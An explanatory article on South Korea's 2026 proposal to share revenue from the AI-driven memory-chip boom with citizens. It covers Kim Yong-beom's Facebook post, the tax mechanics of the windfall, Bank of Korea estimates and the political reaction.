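# South Korea's proposal for an AI "people's dividend"

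## Background: the policy chief, the chipmakers and the terms of the debate

The people's dividend (in Korean, *gungmin baedanggeum*) is a proposal to return part of South Korea's gains from the artificial intelligence boom to all of its citizens. Kim Yong-beom, then policy chief to President Lee Jae Myung, put it forward in a Facebook post on 11 May 2026. The gains come mostly from two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for the data centres that run AI. As demand for those chips rose, the companies' profits and the tax due on them also rose.

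By early December 2026 nobody had received a people's dividend. Parliament had instead created the Future Response Fund, a state fund to hold and spend tax revenue from the chip boom, and the leader of the ruling party had suggested a payment to citizens under another name, the K-Bonus. Much of the dispute until then was about whether Kim had meant to take more money from the companies or to decide how to spend tax they already owed.

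### Kim Yong-beom and his office

Kim was born in 1962 in Muan, in the south-west. He studied economics at Seoul National University and took a doctorate at George Washington University, according to KoreaWho's *Expert Bureaucrat Kim Yong-beom Tackles Complex Economic Crisis* (2025). He entered the civil service by examination in the mid-1980s and made his career in the finance ministry and the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator. Under President Moon Jae-in he was vice chairman of the regulator and first vice minister of economy and finance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Outline of Presidential Office Economic Team Emerges Three Days After Inauguration*. He had also been a senior economist at the World Bank. When Lee chose him, he was running Hashed Open Research, a private organisation focused on blockchain and digital assets. Bloomingbit led its report, *President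 Lee Jae-myung Appoints Kim Yong-beom, CEO of Hashed Open Research*, with that detail.

Lee appointed Kim presidential chief of staff for policy on 6 June 2025, within days of taking office. Some English-language papers call the post "director of national policy" or "chief policy officer". Its holder runs no ministry but coordinates economic and social policy for the president. Kim also had unusual influence over the budget, since the senior secretary for economic growth and a newly created adviser on fiscal planning both answered to him. *Lee Jae-myung's economic playbook* (Choi, 2025) described this arrangement as part of a move to shift control of spending from the finance ministry to the president's staff. Kim later played a key role in tariff negotiations with the United States and gained the president's confidence, according to *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism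 on economic policies* (The Korea Times, 2026). He left office on 1 September 2026. *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief* (Yi, 2026) reported that Lee gave the job a month later to Ha Joon-kyung, until then the growth secretary.

Kim wrote about policy on Facebook throughout his time in office. On 2 April 2026, after trouble in the Middle East had pushed down shares and the won, he posted that the episode had confirmed the market's resilience and predicted calm, Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) reported. On 8 May he published a longer piece titled "At the Threshold of KOSPI 7,500 and 10,000", referring to South Korea's main stock index. He argued that official forecasts rest on GDP growth, which is a poor gauge of a boom like this one. According to Financial News (2026), he wrote that tax revenue in 2026 and 2027 would probably reach historic levels if the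 boom lasted through 2027. Three days later he proposed the people's dividend, which addressed what to do with the money.

By then journalists and investors read these posts for hints of what the government would do next. Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* said they gave early notice of what the president's aides were thinking, and complained that nobody could tell Kim's own opinions from policy. The posts had no official standing, but Kim supervised fiscal planning for the president, so readers had reason to take a post about tax revenue seriously.

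### The president and the two main parties

Lee belongs to the Democratic Party, the larger and more left-leaning of the two main parties, and had campaigned for basic income long before he became president. He won the June 2025 election with 49.42 percent of the vote. According to EY's Korean arm (2025), his party then held 169 of the 298 occupied seats in the National Assembly. That majority was enough to pass laws and budgets without votes from other parties. The conservative People Power Party, the main opposition, held 107 seats.

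The government wanted to invest the chip money in new industries and in the regions. The People Power Party wanted to use it to repay government debt, as The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reported.

Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party leader who proposed the K-Bonus, is a different person from Kim Yong-beom. The party has its own policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, who speaks for the party, not the president. "Blue House" and "Cheong Wa Dae" both mean the presidential office.

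### Memory chips and the stock market

Samsung Electronics makes phones, televisions and household appliances as well as chips, while SK hynix makes little besides memory. KDI (2026), the state economic think tank, defines memory chips in its policy magazine as those that store data and supply it when needed, and lists DRAM and NAND flash as the main kinds. DRAM holds the data a processor is currently using and loses it when the power goes off, while NAND flash keeps data without power.

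AI data centres need a great deal of both, especially fast DRAM. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, which the processor has to fetch from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. If memory delivers them too slowly, an expensive processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, eases the problem by stacking layers of DRAM right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all HBM. By the end of April 2026, supply had fallen so far behind demand that some big customers were getting about half the memory they needed, according to Financial News' *Relentless Semiconductor Rally Pushes Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix to 43%* (2026).

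The two firms' share prices rose accordingly, taking them from 37 percent of the KOSPI's total market value at the start of 2026 to 43.1 percent at the end of April, counting Samsung's preferred shares. Financial News' *Why Is My Account the Only One in the Red?* (2026) reported from Korea Exchange data that they passed half for the first time on 27 May, at 50.44 percent. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Jump from 39% to 52%* (2026) gave 51.5 percent for 13 May, but that figure refers to the KOSPI 200, a narrower index of large companies. Their share of the whole market was probably between 43 and 50 percent when Kim's post appeared.

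The KOSPI weights each company by its market value, so when the two chipmakers make up half the index, a 10 percent fall in both stocks lowers it by 5 percent even if no other price moves. Their gains can also outweigh losses elsewhere. On 27 May, the index rose although 826 stocks fell and only 77 rose.

### Profit, tax and revenue

Several terms in the debate sound alike but mean different things. The example of an imaginary country whose only taxpayer is a chipmaker is enough to show how they differ.

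In a boom year the chipmaker earns a profit of 400 billion won and pays 25 percent of it in tax. The government had budgeted for 80 billion won in tax that year. If revenue had followed its trend of the past ten years, it would have been 50 billion won. The chipmaker needs a profit of, say, 160 billion won to keep its investors and build its next plant.

| Term | Calculation | Billion won |
|---|---|---|
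| Profit | Sales minus costs | 400 |
| Excess profit | 400 earned − 160 needed | 240 |
| Tax at existing rates | 25% of 400 | 100 |
| Excess tax revenue | 100 collected − 80 budgeted | 20 |
| Above-trend revenue | 80 budgeted − 50 on trend | 30 |
| Windfall tax | A new 20% levy on the 240 of excess profit | 48, on top of the 100 |

The 160 billion won is the least certain figure here, because company accounts don't record what a firm "needs" to earn and participants in the Korean debate haven't agreed on how to measure it. If the chipmaker can persuade the government that its next plant requires 300 billion won, its excess profit falls from 240 billion won to 100 billion and the windfall tax from 48 billion to 20 billion. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) cites critics who add that oil refiners also had huge windfalls in past commodity booms, so it is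 unclear why only chipmakers' profits should count as excessive.

A windfall tax on excess profit requires that number, but calculating excess tax revenue requires only the amount the government collected and the amount it had forecast. Kim said he was writing about how to use excess tax revenue, not proposing a windfall tax. In the example, he would be discussing how to use the 20 billion won, and the chipmaker's tax bill would stay at 100 billion won. But he also used the term "excess profits" in his post, which helps explain why some readers thought he wanted to charge the companies more.

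Excess tax revenue and above-trend revenue are harder to tell apart, and the English-language press does little to clarify the difference. The budget ministry defines above-trend revenue as the amount by which tax revenue in next year's budget exceeds the trend, which it bases on the average annual growth of actual collections over the past ten years, according to Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026). The government can therefore set the money aside before collecting it. Excess tax revenue appears later, once collections exceed the budgeted amount. Better forecasting can turn excess tax revenue into above-trend revenue. If the hypothetical government had foreseen the boom and budgeted for the full 100 billion won, it would have no excess tax revenue and 50 billion won in above-trend revenue.

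The two Korean terms differ by a syllable or so: *chogwa sesu* means excess tax revenue, and *chuga sesu*, literally "additional tax revenue", is used for above-trend revenue. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) translates the second as "windfall revenue", which is unfortunate because no windfall tax is involved. Other reports call both kinds "excess".

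The government has a legal reason to care about the label. BizHanKook's *'Surplus Tax Revenue' or 'Additional Tax Revenue'?* explains the order in which the National Finance Act requires surplus tax revenue to be spent. Local governments and schools come first. At the shares of national tax that Money Today gives, 19.24 and 20.79 percent, they would take about 8 billion of the invented country's 20 billion won. At least 30 percent of the remaining 12 billion, or 3.6 billion, goes to a fund that repays public debts. The rest must pay down other national debt before any of it can support new spending. Opposition parties and some tax experts accuse the government of inventing a category to get around these rules. The ministry replies that the two concepts differ, because its category reflects structural change or a big industrial cycle, while surplus tax revenue reflects short-term surprises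 and forecasting errors. The ministry has a point on the arithmetic, but the definition does not settle whether above-trend revenue should be exempt from the debt rules.

### Where the money could go

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone in a group, with no means test or work requirement. A single payment from one good year's revenue would not qualify, even if everyone received it. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from oil revenue or budget surpluses. A government may save the fund's returns, spend them on services or pay them out. The Future Response Fund, which the English-language press often shortens to "Future Fund", is meant both to save and to spend.

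Once the main budget has passed, new spending requires a supplementary budget, a change to the year's budget that parliament must approve. This is a practical obstacle for the K-Bonus because the Future Response Fund's spending plan for 2027 includes no such payment. A fiscal researcher quoted in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) said the government could not add one without going back to parliament.

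### One proposal, several English names

Kim called *gungmin baedanggeum* a provisional name. *Gungmin* can mean the nation, the people or the citizens, and English translations have used all three. Asia Business Daily and The Korea Times write "national dividend". Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) uses "universal citizen dividend". A headline listed under Hankyoreh's *Blue House policy chief resigns* (2026) uses "people's dividend", while the American news agency Bloomberg wrote of an "AI dividend".

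*Baedanggeum* is the ordinary word for what a company pays its shareholders. Neither the Korean name nor its translations make clear whether the money would come from the companies or from the treasury. Since December, The Korea Times has added to the confusion by also using "national dividend" for the K-Bonus. Kim Yong-beom proposed the people's dividend in May 2026 as a principle with several possible uses. The K-Bonus, which Kim Min-seok proposed in November, is a payment to citizens in response to falling real incomes.

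### Main events, May to December 2026

- 11 May: Kim Yong-beom proposes the people's dividend on Facebook.
- 12 May: The KOSPI falls by as much as 5.1 percent during trading, and the presidential office calls the post a personal opinion.
- 22 June: The KOSPI closes at a record 9,114.55, according to Financial News' *SK hynix Overtakes Samsung Electronics to Become Top KOSPI Company* (2026).
- 5 July: The government and the Democratic Party agree to create the Future Response Fund, Financial News (2026) reports.
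- 1 September: Lee accepts Kim's resignation; the cabinet approves a 2027 budget that includes the fund.
- 23 November: The KOSPI drops below 5,000 during trading, Ko and Hwang (2026) report for the news agency Yonhap.
- 30 November: Kim Min-seok proposes the K-Bonus.
- 2 December: The National Assembly passes the 2027 budget and establishes the Future Response Fund.

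## How the profits of Samsung and SK hynix became tax revenue

Memory plants take years to build, so when AI companies ordered more memory than the existing plants could make, prices rose well before output did. Most of the price increase went into the makers' profits. The makers paid some of the tax on those profits within months and most of it a year later.

### From shortage to profit

Lee Seung-woo, head of research at the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, says in KDI's policy magazine that AI needs memory for the KV cache as well as for the model itself. The cache stores what the model has already processed in a conversation or document, so it grows as the text gets longer. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make it grow even faster because several of them save, copy and consult the same material.

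Ordinary memory probably accounts for much of the windfall, though HBM gets most of the attention. SK hynix had 59 percent of the HBM market in 2025 and Samsung only about 20 percent, yet Samsung's profits soared too. Rupani (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributed Samsung's strong first quarter of 2026 to AI-related demand for memory but listed HBM among its weak spots. HBM is made of DRAM, so each production line switched to HBM leaves less ordinary DRAM for servers, phones and laptops. In July the Bank of Korea, the central bank, told a lawmaker that supply was growing slowly while demand surged, according to Central Banking's *BoK sees AI boom continuing*.

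When chip prices rise, profits rise by a larger percentage, because a plant costs about the same to run whatever its chips sell for. If a chip costs 8 dollars to make and sells for 10, the maker earns 2 dollars. If the price rises by half, to 15 dollars, the maker earns 7 dollars, more than three times as much.

Samsung's accounts show the same effect. In the third quarter of 2025, Samsung Electronics (2025) reported an operating profit of 12.2 trillion won on sales of 86.1 trillion. For the fourth quarter, Samsung Electronics (2026) estimated a profit of about 20 trillion won on sales of 93 trillion, an increase of about 64 percent in profit and 8 percent in sales. In the first quarter of 2026, sales rose again to 133.9 trillion won, and profit beat analysts' forecasts. The Asia Business Daily's *BOK* (2026) quoted the central bank as saying that higher export prices, led by chips, had improved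 Korean companies' profits that quarter.

Samsung published those first-quarter results on 30 April, before Kim Yong-beom proposed the people's dividend on 11 May. According to Lee Seung-woo, Samsung had the fourth-largest operating profit of any company in the world that quarter, and SK hynix had the seventh-largest.

Over the first three quarters of 2026, Samsung and SK hynix's combined operating profit was 384.1 trillion won higher than a year earlier. That was 81 percent of the increase at all listed South Korean companies, according to a Bank of Korea study covered in *Chips' "Concentrated Boom"* (Hong, 2026). On 26 November, the Bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, estimated the chip companies' operating profit for the whole year at close to 700 trillion won, more than a fifth of national income. Wages and profits have usually split that income about evenly, but Shin expected 40 percent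 to go to wages and 60 percent to profits in 2026, according to *Nominal GDP to Pass 3,000 Trillion Won This Year* (Lee Do-hoon, 2026).

### From profit to tax

A company's taxable profit differs from the operating profit in its earnings release. It also includes interest and other financial items, and the company can deduct losses from earlier years. Foreign subsidiaries generally pay tax where they operate. Operating profit is still a fair starting point for estimating the tax owed by chipmakers with most of their plants in South Korea.

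The top rate of national corporate tax is 25 percent for profits earned in 2026, one percentage point more than for 2025. Lower rates on the first 300 billion won of profit make almost no difference to the tax bill of a company the size of Samsung. Investment reduces the bill more, because a large company that builds a chip plant can subtract 20 percent of the cost from its tax, although a minimum tax keeps the bill from falling below 17 percent of taxable profit.

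Suppose a chipmaker has a taxable profit of 100 trillion won in 2026, 30 trillion in the first half and 70 trillion in the second. It spends 20 trillion won on a new plant and claims the credit in its final return.

| Step | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Taxable profit | 100 |
| Tax at 25% | 25 |
| Credit of 20% on the new plant | −4 |
| Tax due for 2026 | 21 |
| Paid in August 2026, on first-half profit | 7.5 |
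| Paid by the end of March 2027 | 13.5 |

If the plant cost 50 trillion won instead, the credit would be 10 trillion, enough to cut the tax bill to 15 trillion. But the minimum tax would be 17 trillion, so the company would pay that and carry the unused 2 trillion of credit into later years.

In this example, the choice between operating profit and net profit also makes a difference of 21 trillion won, because net profit is what remains after tax. Jung (2026), in *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them*, quoted a labour scholar who pointed out that South Korea had not even settled which of the two to use when calculating excess profit.

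The last two rows show why a boom in 2026 adds so much tax revenue to the 2027 budget. A company pays part of its tax in August, based on its first-half profit, and the rest after the year ends. When profit is rising quickly, the second payment is much larger. In the example, nearly two-thirds of the tax on 2026 profits reaches the treasury in 2027.

Corporate tax is the largest part of the windfall, but other taxes rise with it. According to Hong (2026), in *Samsung and SK hynix Bonuses of 60 Trillion Won*, the Bank of Korea expected the two companies to pay about 60 trillion won in bonuses in 2027, and households to receive about 11 trillion won of their dividends. The companies can deduct bonuses from their taxable profit, which saves them up to a quarter of a won in tax for each won they pay out. But employees pay at least 38 percent on income above 150 million won a year, so bonuses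 taxed at that rate or higher increase total tax revenue.

Share trading brings in money sooner. Sellers of KOSPI shares pay about 0.2 percent of the sale price in tax, whether or not they made a profit. By mid-June 2026, the value of shares traded on the KOSPI that year had passed the full-year record of 3,825 trillion won, set in 2021. A 0.2 percent tax on that amount yields roughly 7.7 trillion won. This revenue depends on a busy market, however, and share prices fell sharply after mid-June.

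### The government's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The original 2026 budget assumed 390.2 trillion won in national tax revenue. In March, while preparing a supplementary budget in response to the trouble in the Middle East, the government raised the forecast by 25.2 trillion won to 415.4 trillion. That increase was already part of the government's plans when Kim wrote his post. Any revenue above 415.4 trillion won in 2026, and the larger sums expected in 2027, were still open to debate.

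Oh Jong-hyun, who heads tax research at the Korea Institute of Public Finance, wrote in the July issue of KDI's magazine that the boom had been steeper than expected and that many forecasters thought revenue would exceed even the March figure. Revenue is hard to forecast partly because officials prepare the estimate months before the budget year begins. The tax base has also become less predictable as it has grown more dependent on chips and asset markets.

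On 1 September the government published its 2027 budget, which estimated above-trend revenue at 162.3 trillion won, Kim Hyun-dong (2026) reported in *2027 Budget Proposal*. The government assigned this money to the Future Response Fund. The amount equals 39 percent of the total national tax revenue that the government had forecast in March for 2026. The budget would also raise spending by 12.8 percent while cutting the government's main deficit measure from 3.9 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent, a combination governments can rarely achieve in one year.

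The 162.3 trillion won was still a forecast. The August payments had given the government some evidence about first-half profits, but the final returns for 2026 were not due until March 2027.

### The Bank of Korea's 576 trillion won

On 29 November the Bank of Korea published an issue note on how income from chips spreads through the economy, with an estimate of how much extra income the boom had created and who would end up with it. Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party leader, quoted the estimate the next day when he proposed the K-Bonus, according to the newspaper Electronic Times.

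The Bank worked with value added, which is a company's sales minus the materials and services it buys from others. It goes mainly to wages and profits. According to *Chips' Excess Value Added Is 576 Trillion Won* (Jeong, 2026), the Bank compared the 2026 value added of all South Korean companies outside finance, about 2,392 trillion won, with its trend over the past ten years. This was about 576 trillion won above the trend, or nearly a quarter of the total. The Bank then followed that excess through wages, dividends and taxes.

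| Stage | Recipient | Trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| First division | Company profits | 520 |
| | Wages | 55 |
| After dividends and taxes | Companies | 328 |
| | Government | 177 |
| | Households | 41 |
| | Financial institutions and abroad | 30 |

The first two rows add up to 575 because of rounding. The figures that politicians quote for companies, government and households add up to 546, which leaves 30 trillion won, or 5 percent. Jeong reported that this money goes to financial institutions and abroad, probably in part as dividends to foreign shareholders. Hong (2026), in *Record Chip Boom Makes 576 Trillion Won*, wrote instead that it would flow into investment, public spending and consumption over time. Jeong's account makes more sense, because those are the ways the Bank expects companies, the government and households to use the other 95 percent.

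The Bank's estimate covers all companies outside finance, so an unusually good year for any other industry would also count as part of the "chip" windfall. The error is probably modest, since Samsung and SK hynix accounted for 81 percent of the rise in listed companies' profits. The choice of trend matters more, because the past ten years include the slump of 2023 and a different starting point would give a different number. The 576 trillion won also does not measure excess profit, because the Bank did not estimate what the companies need.

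Households start with 55 trillion won in extra wages but finish with 41 trillion, evidently because taxes and other deductions take more than dividends add. The Bank noted that the extra pay goes largely to IT workers as bonuses, on which income tax is relatively high. It also said that so little went to wages in the first place because companies cannot change pay and staffing as fast as chip prices move. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, combined sales at Samsung and SK hynix grew to 3.2 times their earlier level, while their workforce grew by 6 percent.

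The government's 177 trillion won is roughly consistent with the tax rules. Taxing the Bank's profit figure of 520 trillion won at a quarter would raise 130 trillion won. This is only a rough check, because the profit figure includes depreciation, which companies can deduct, and leaves out tax credits. But it suggests that corporate tax supplies most of the government's share, and that taxes on wages and dividends, along with other levies, supply much of the rest.

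The 177 trillion won is the government's share of extra income created in 2026, and the 162.3 trillion is above-trend revenue in the 2027 budget. Much of this money is the same because tax is paid after the income is earned. Adding the two figures would therefore count much of it twice.

Companies keep the largest share. The Bank expected them to invest 62 trillion of their 328 trillion won in 2026 and to hold the other 266 trillion in cash, deposits and other financial assets. In the past, listed companies that ended a year with 10 percent more cash raised investment by 1.5 to 1.7 percent the year after. The Bank thought investment was more likely to respond strongly this time than in 2015 and 2016, when companies also built up cash but had little reason to expand. If Samsung and SK hynix spend the money on plants in South Korea, their investment tax credits will grow and reduce the future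 tax windfall.

### A lasting change or another cycle

Kim's proposal assumed that the AI boom was a structural change, but the memory industry has long been cyclical. Companies build plants when prices are high, the plants open at about the same time, and prices fall. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body whose figures KDI published, recorded one such fall in 2023 and forecast two more years of growth from 2025.

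| Year | World memory sales (billion dollars) | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 129.8 | |
| 2023 | 92.3 | −29% |
| 2024 | 165.5 | +79% |
| 2025 | 230.0 | +39% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 803.9 | +250% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,062.0 | +32% |

High fixed costs enlarge chipmakers' profits when prices rise and wipe them out when prices fall. Samsung's operating profit fell to 2.43 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023, according to Hwang's *Samsung flags Q3 earnings shock*. Value added was only 18.9 percent of the value of South Korea's chip output that year and 50.3 percent the next, according to Bank of Korea tables cited in *Chip Value-Added Ratio Up 2.7-Fold in a Year* (Hong, 2026).

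The slump also reduced tax revenue. In 2023 the government collected about 56 trillion won less than it had budgeted. Corporate tax made up a large part of the gap, though a cooling property market also contributed. Corporate tax receipts rose from 55.5 trillion won in 2020 to 103.6 trillion in 2022, then fell to 62.5 trillion in 2024 before recovering to 84.6 trillion in 2025. Memory sales rebounded by 79 percent in 2024, but that year's tax receipts still reflected the poor profits of 2023.

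Lee Seung-woo argues that this boom is different because AI companies buy memory to make their models perform better, whereas computer makers used to treat it as a cost to keep down. Memory has averaged about 24 percent of the world chip market over the past 50 years, and Lee expected it to reach almost half in 2026. But Lee thinks the industry cannot escape its cycles, and expects overinvestment and sharp price falls. On this view, revenue will still have bad years even though average demand has risen.

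The Bank of Korea was more confident about the near future. In July it expected the boom to last for some time. In late November, after the KOSPI had fallen below 5,000, it raised its 2027 economic growth forecast from 2.9 to 4.1 percent. Shin said sales information from chip companies solidly supported the new forecast. The Bank also expected value added to exceed its trend by even more in 2027 than in 2026.

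Lee Jae-ho, a deputy head of research at the same institution, gave halted data centre projects in the United States and fears of a bubble in AI investment as reasons for doubt. IT companies now account for 46 percent of South Korean manufacturers' spending on equipment, so a chip slump would reduce investment as well as exports. Choi, in *The 'price' of semiconductor determines the signs of recovery in domestic demand*, reported concern that tax revenue would fluctuate more as the economy relied more on IT manufacturing. Earlier booms ended when chipmakers invested heavily in new capacity, and Ahn Hong-sang of the industry ministry warned that Micron and the Chinese memory maker CXMT were doing so.

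There is fairly strong evidence that tax revenue will be high in 2027, partly because companies will pay much of that year's corporate tax on profits they earned in 2026. Nobody has a reliable forecast for later years. If chip prices fell sharply in the middle of 2027, most of the drop in corporate tax revenue would come in 2028, after the government had already committed the money from the good years.

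The end of the boom would matter less for a single payment than for one that citizens expect every year. The government can fund a single payment from revenue it has already collected, but a yearly payment needs revenue that continues through a slump. Oh Jong-hyun argues similarly that, for public spending in general, the more temporary the revenue, the safer it is to choose spending the government can easily reverse.

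## The Facebook post of 11 May 2026 and the replies to it

Around midnight on 11 May, Kim Yong-beom posted an essay on Facebook titled "A Country at a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy for the AI Era". He wrote about industry, start-ups, culture and immigration as well as tax revenue. Nearly all the replies were about a few sentences in which he argued that part of the boom's gains should return to all citizens. He provisionally called this principle the people's dividend.

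### The argument step by step

Kim saw AI as a new kind of industrial infrastructure with South Korea at its centre, and thought that people who treat the boom as an ordinary export upswing often misread it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026). Companies first built data centres to train AI models. Demand then spread to inference (running finished models for users), AI agents, robots and "sovereign AI" (systems that a country controls itself). Kim wrote that each of these uses needs more memory than earlier systems did and adds to existing demand rather than replacing it. He also expected orders to continue once the data centres were running, because customers would keep upgrading.

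Very few companies can make advanced memory, and governments now treat their supply chains as a national security issue. Kim added that South Korea makes batteries, displays, power equipment and industrial machinery as well as chips. He wrote that the United States leads in design but has a limited manufacturing base, and that China manufactures on a huge scale but other countries don't fully trust it.

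Kim concluded that if the change in demand is structural, South Korea could for the first time earn excess profits year after year. He called this a "technology monopoly economy". The phrase is too strong, since Samsung and SK hynix compete with each other and with Micron, but excess profits can last without a monopoly for as long as competitors can't add capacity.

Kim expected most of the benefit from the profits to go to shareholders of memory companies, key engineers and people who own assets in and around Seoul. He thought much of the middle class would gain only indirectly, through a stronger won, limited government transfers and a modest rise in the value of their assets. In its November estimate, the Bank of Korea put households' share of the 576 trillion won in extra income at only 41 trillion won, which supports Kim's general point.

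Kim's last step was a moral argument that the gains came from an industrial base the whole nation had built over half a century, so part of them should be "structurally returned to all citizens".

| Claim | Kind of claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep memory scarce for years | Forecast | The windfall is short |
| South Korea can earn lasting excess profits | Forecast | A permanent scheme has no permanent source of money |
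| The profits go mainly to shareholders, key engineers and asset owners around Seoul | Factual | There is less inequality to correct |
| The whole nation built the industrial base | Historical judgement | Citizens have no special claim on the gains |
| People who helped build the base should share in the gains | Moral | The history creates no duty to pay anyone |

Kim's conclusion depends mainly on the last two claims. The forecasts affect how much money there is and how long it lasts. But even if the boom ended next year, people who had contributed to the industry would have the same claim on the profits it had already earned.

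The historical claim is plausible in outline. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* noted that the chipmakers have benefited from incentives and state support. In the news site Pressian's *The Hidden Co-Stars of the Chip Legend* (2026), Choi Yong-rak gave the government and workers joint credit for the industry's success. Lee Jin-soon of Sungkonghoe University also described chips as an industry the nation had nurtured. In a column summarised by the news digest Slow News, Lee called for rules on sharing excess profits in every strategic industry the state supports.

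Using this history to justify a particular amount, or equal shares, is much harder. Two weeks before Kim's post, the Democratic Party lawmaker Moon Geum-joo had argued that the chip boom came at the expense of farmers and fishermen, because South Korea opened its food markets in the trade agreements that helped its exporters. Financial News reported that Moon wanted rural communities to receive a share of the benefits. If contribution or sacrifice creates a claim, people who gave up more should presumably receive more. Companies can also reply that they already repay the country through taxes and wages.

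Kim also described spending part of the excess profits on social stability and the costs of adapting to AI as part of the "cost of maintaining the system". This reason could justify helping people who lose out even if the chipmakers had succeeded without any public support. But it would justify help according to need, so a wealthy Samsung shareholder would have little claim to it.

Kim also argued that the government should decide in advance how to use excess tax revenue. It had spent such revenue ad hoc during the chip boom of 2021 and 2022. He warned that the new boom could be far larger and that the government might waste a rare opportunity by doing so again. He pointed to Norway, which saves its oil revenue in a sovereign wealth fund. This argument is probably the strongest part of his case, because corporate tax receipts did fall sharply after 2022. But a plan to repay debt would satisfy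 it as well as a plan to pay citizens.

If the money is tax that companies already owe, the claim that the whole nation built the industry matters less than it seems to, because a government can spend tax revenue on its citizens without showing that they helped to earn it. The claim would be essential if the government wanted to take more from the companies, and that may be one reason so many readers thought Kim wanted to do so.

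### What he proposed, and what he left open

Kim said the money could go to start-up funds for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, higher pensions for the elderly, and education accounts to help people adapt to AI. He also mentioned reducing national debt and building a sovereign wealth fund as a long-term reserve, according to Asia Business Daily.

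None of the five programmes would pay every citizen. A company dividend pays the same amount per share, but a middle-aged office worker in Seoul might get nothing directly from these except an education account. "All citizens" therefore seems to have meant the public as a whole. Readers who expected equal cash payments were relying more on the name "people's dividend" than on Kim's examples.

Kim gave separate reasons for some of these uses elsewhere in the essay. He doubted that policies to preserve existing jobs could work for long while AI was replacing routine tasks, so he wanted to guarantee everyone one chance in life to start a business, with a safety net if it failed. He thought people would still be needed for relationships, expression and meaning as AI took over more production, and he saw support for the arts as a way to distribute income. He also proposed using immigration to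 attract AI and chip engineers and secure enough care workers, but this had little to do with the dividend.

He set no amount or date, did not choose between cash, services and savings, and proposed no law. The choice of law would have mattered because, under the National Finance Act, his programmes would have been funded only after local governments, schools and debt repayment, unless parliament changed the rules or the government found another route.

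Kim also set a condition, writing that without excess tax revenue the people's dividend was a hollow idea. In mid-May this condition was only partly met. Slow News reported that corporate tax revenue was likely to rise from 85 trillion won in 2025 to more than 120 trillion in 2026, but the government had already assigned the extra money to debt repayment and the supplementary budget. But by June the government expected Samsung and SK hynix alone to pay around 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026).

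Taken literally, the condition means that an accurate forecast would eliminate the people's dividend, even though the treasury would hold just as much money. Kim presumably meant revenue that the government would not have had without the boom.

### "Excess profits" and Kim's clarification

Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue* pointed out that Kim repeatedly used "excess profit" and "surplus earnings" alongside "extra tax revenue". The Korean terms for excess profit (*chogwa iik*) and excess tax revenue (*chogwa sesu*) also look similar.

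After describing Norway's fund, Kim asked how South Korea should institutionalise structural excess profits for society, and said he wanted to call that principle the people's dividend. He ended by saying he hoped South Korea would be the first country to return the excess profits of the AI era to people's lives. Someone who read only these passages could reasonably conclude that companies would have to hand over part of their profits.

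Other passages show that he meant tax revenue. He wrote that if the boom led to record excess tax revenue, the government would naturally have to consider how to use it. His example from 2021 and 2022 was also about tax revenue. The best evidence is that Kim called the idea hollow without excess tax revenue. He would have had no reason to say this if he had been proposing a new charge on companies, which would raise money whether or not ordinary taxes exceeded the forecast.

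Even careful readers had trouble telling whether the money would come from company profits or tax revenue. On 12 May, Financial News wrote that the scheme would return part of the chipmakers' excess profits to the public, and in the next sentence that people understood it as a way to redistribute excess tax revenue.

Kim clarified the proposal that day, while share prices were falling. He said he wanted to use excess tax revenue from the AI boom and was not calling for a new windfall tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026). According to Slow News, he told a reporter from the Chosun Ilbo, a conservative daily, that he did not mean raising taxes. Kim had now said where the money would come from, but not how much of it should go to citizens or in what form.

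### The presidential office and the president

The presidential office on 12 May called the proposal "a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion or review", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*.

President Lee defended Kim on X the next day. He shared a news report about Park Su-young, a People Power Party lawmaker who had described the proposal as a system for distributing corporate profits. Lee wrote that Kim had been talking about distributing excess tax revenue, and that some media outlets had edited his remarks to spread "malicious fake news". Sung (2026), in *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom's Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits*, quoted Lee as asking why this continued after Kim had explained himself. Lee added that baseless political attacks can undermine democracy.

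Lee was right about the source of the money. But Kim had written about returning excess profits, so the accusation of malice was less fair to people who had read the post before the clarification than to those who repeated the claim afterwards.

The two statements are compatible, since Lee corrected a description of the proposal without adopting it as policy. But translations of Lee's post differ on his summary of Kim's words. In Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), Lee wrote that Kim had said the government "is reviewing a plan" to distribute the revenue, which would contradict the presidential office. In Sung's translation, Kim spoke only of "a review of a plan", which leaves open whether the review had started. Sung's version fits Kim's post better, since Kim proposed a principle for discussion and did not announce a review.

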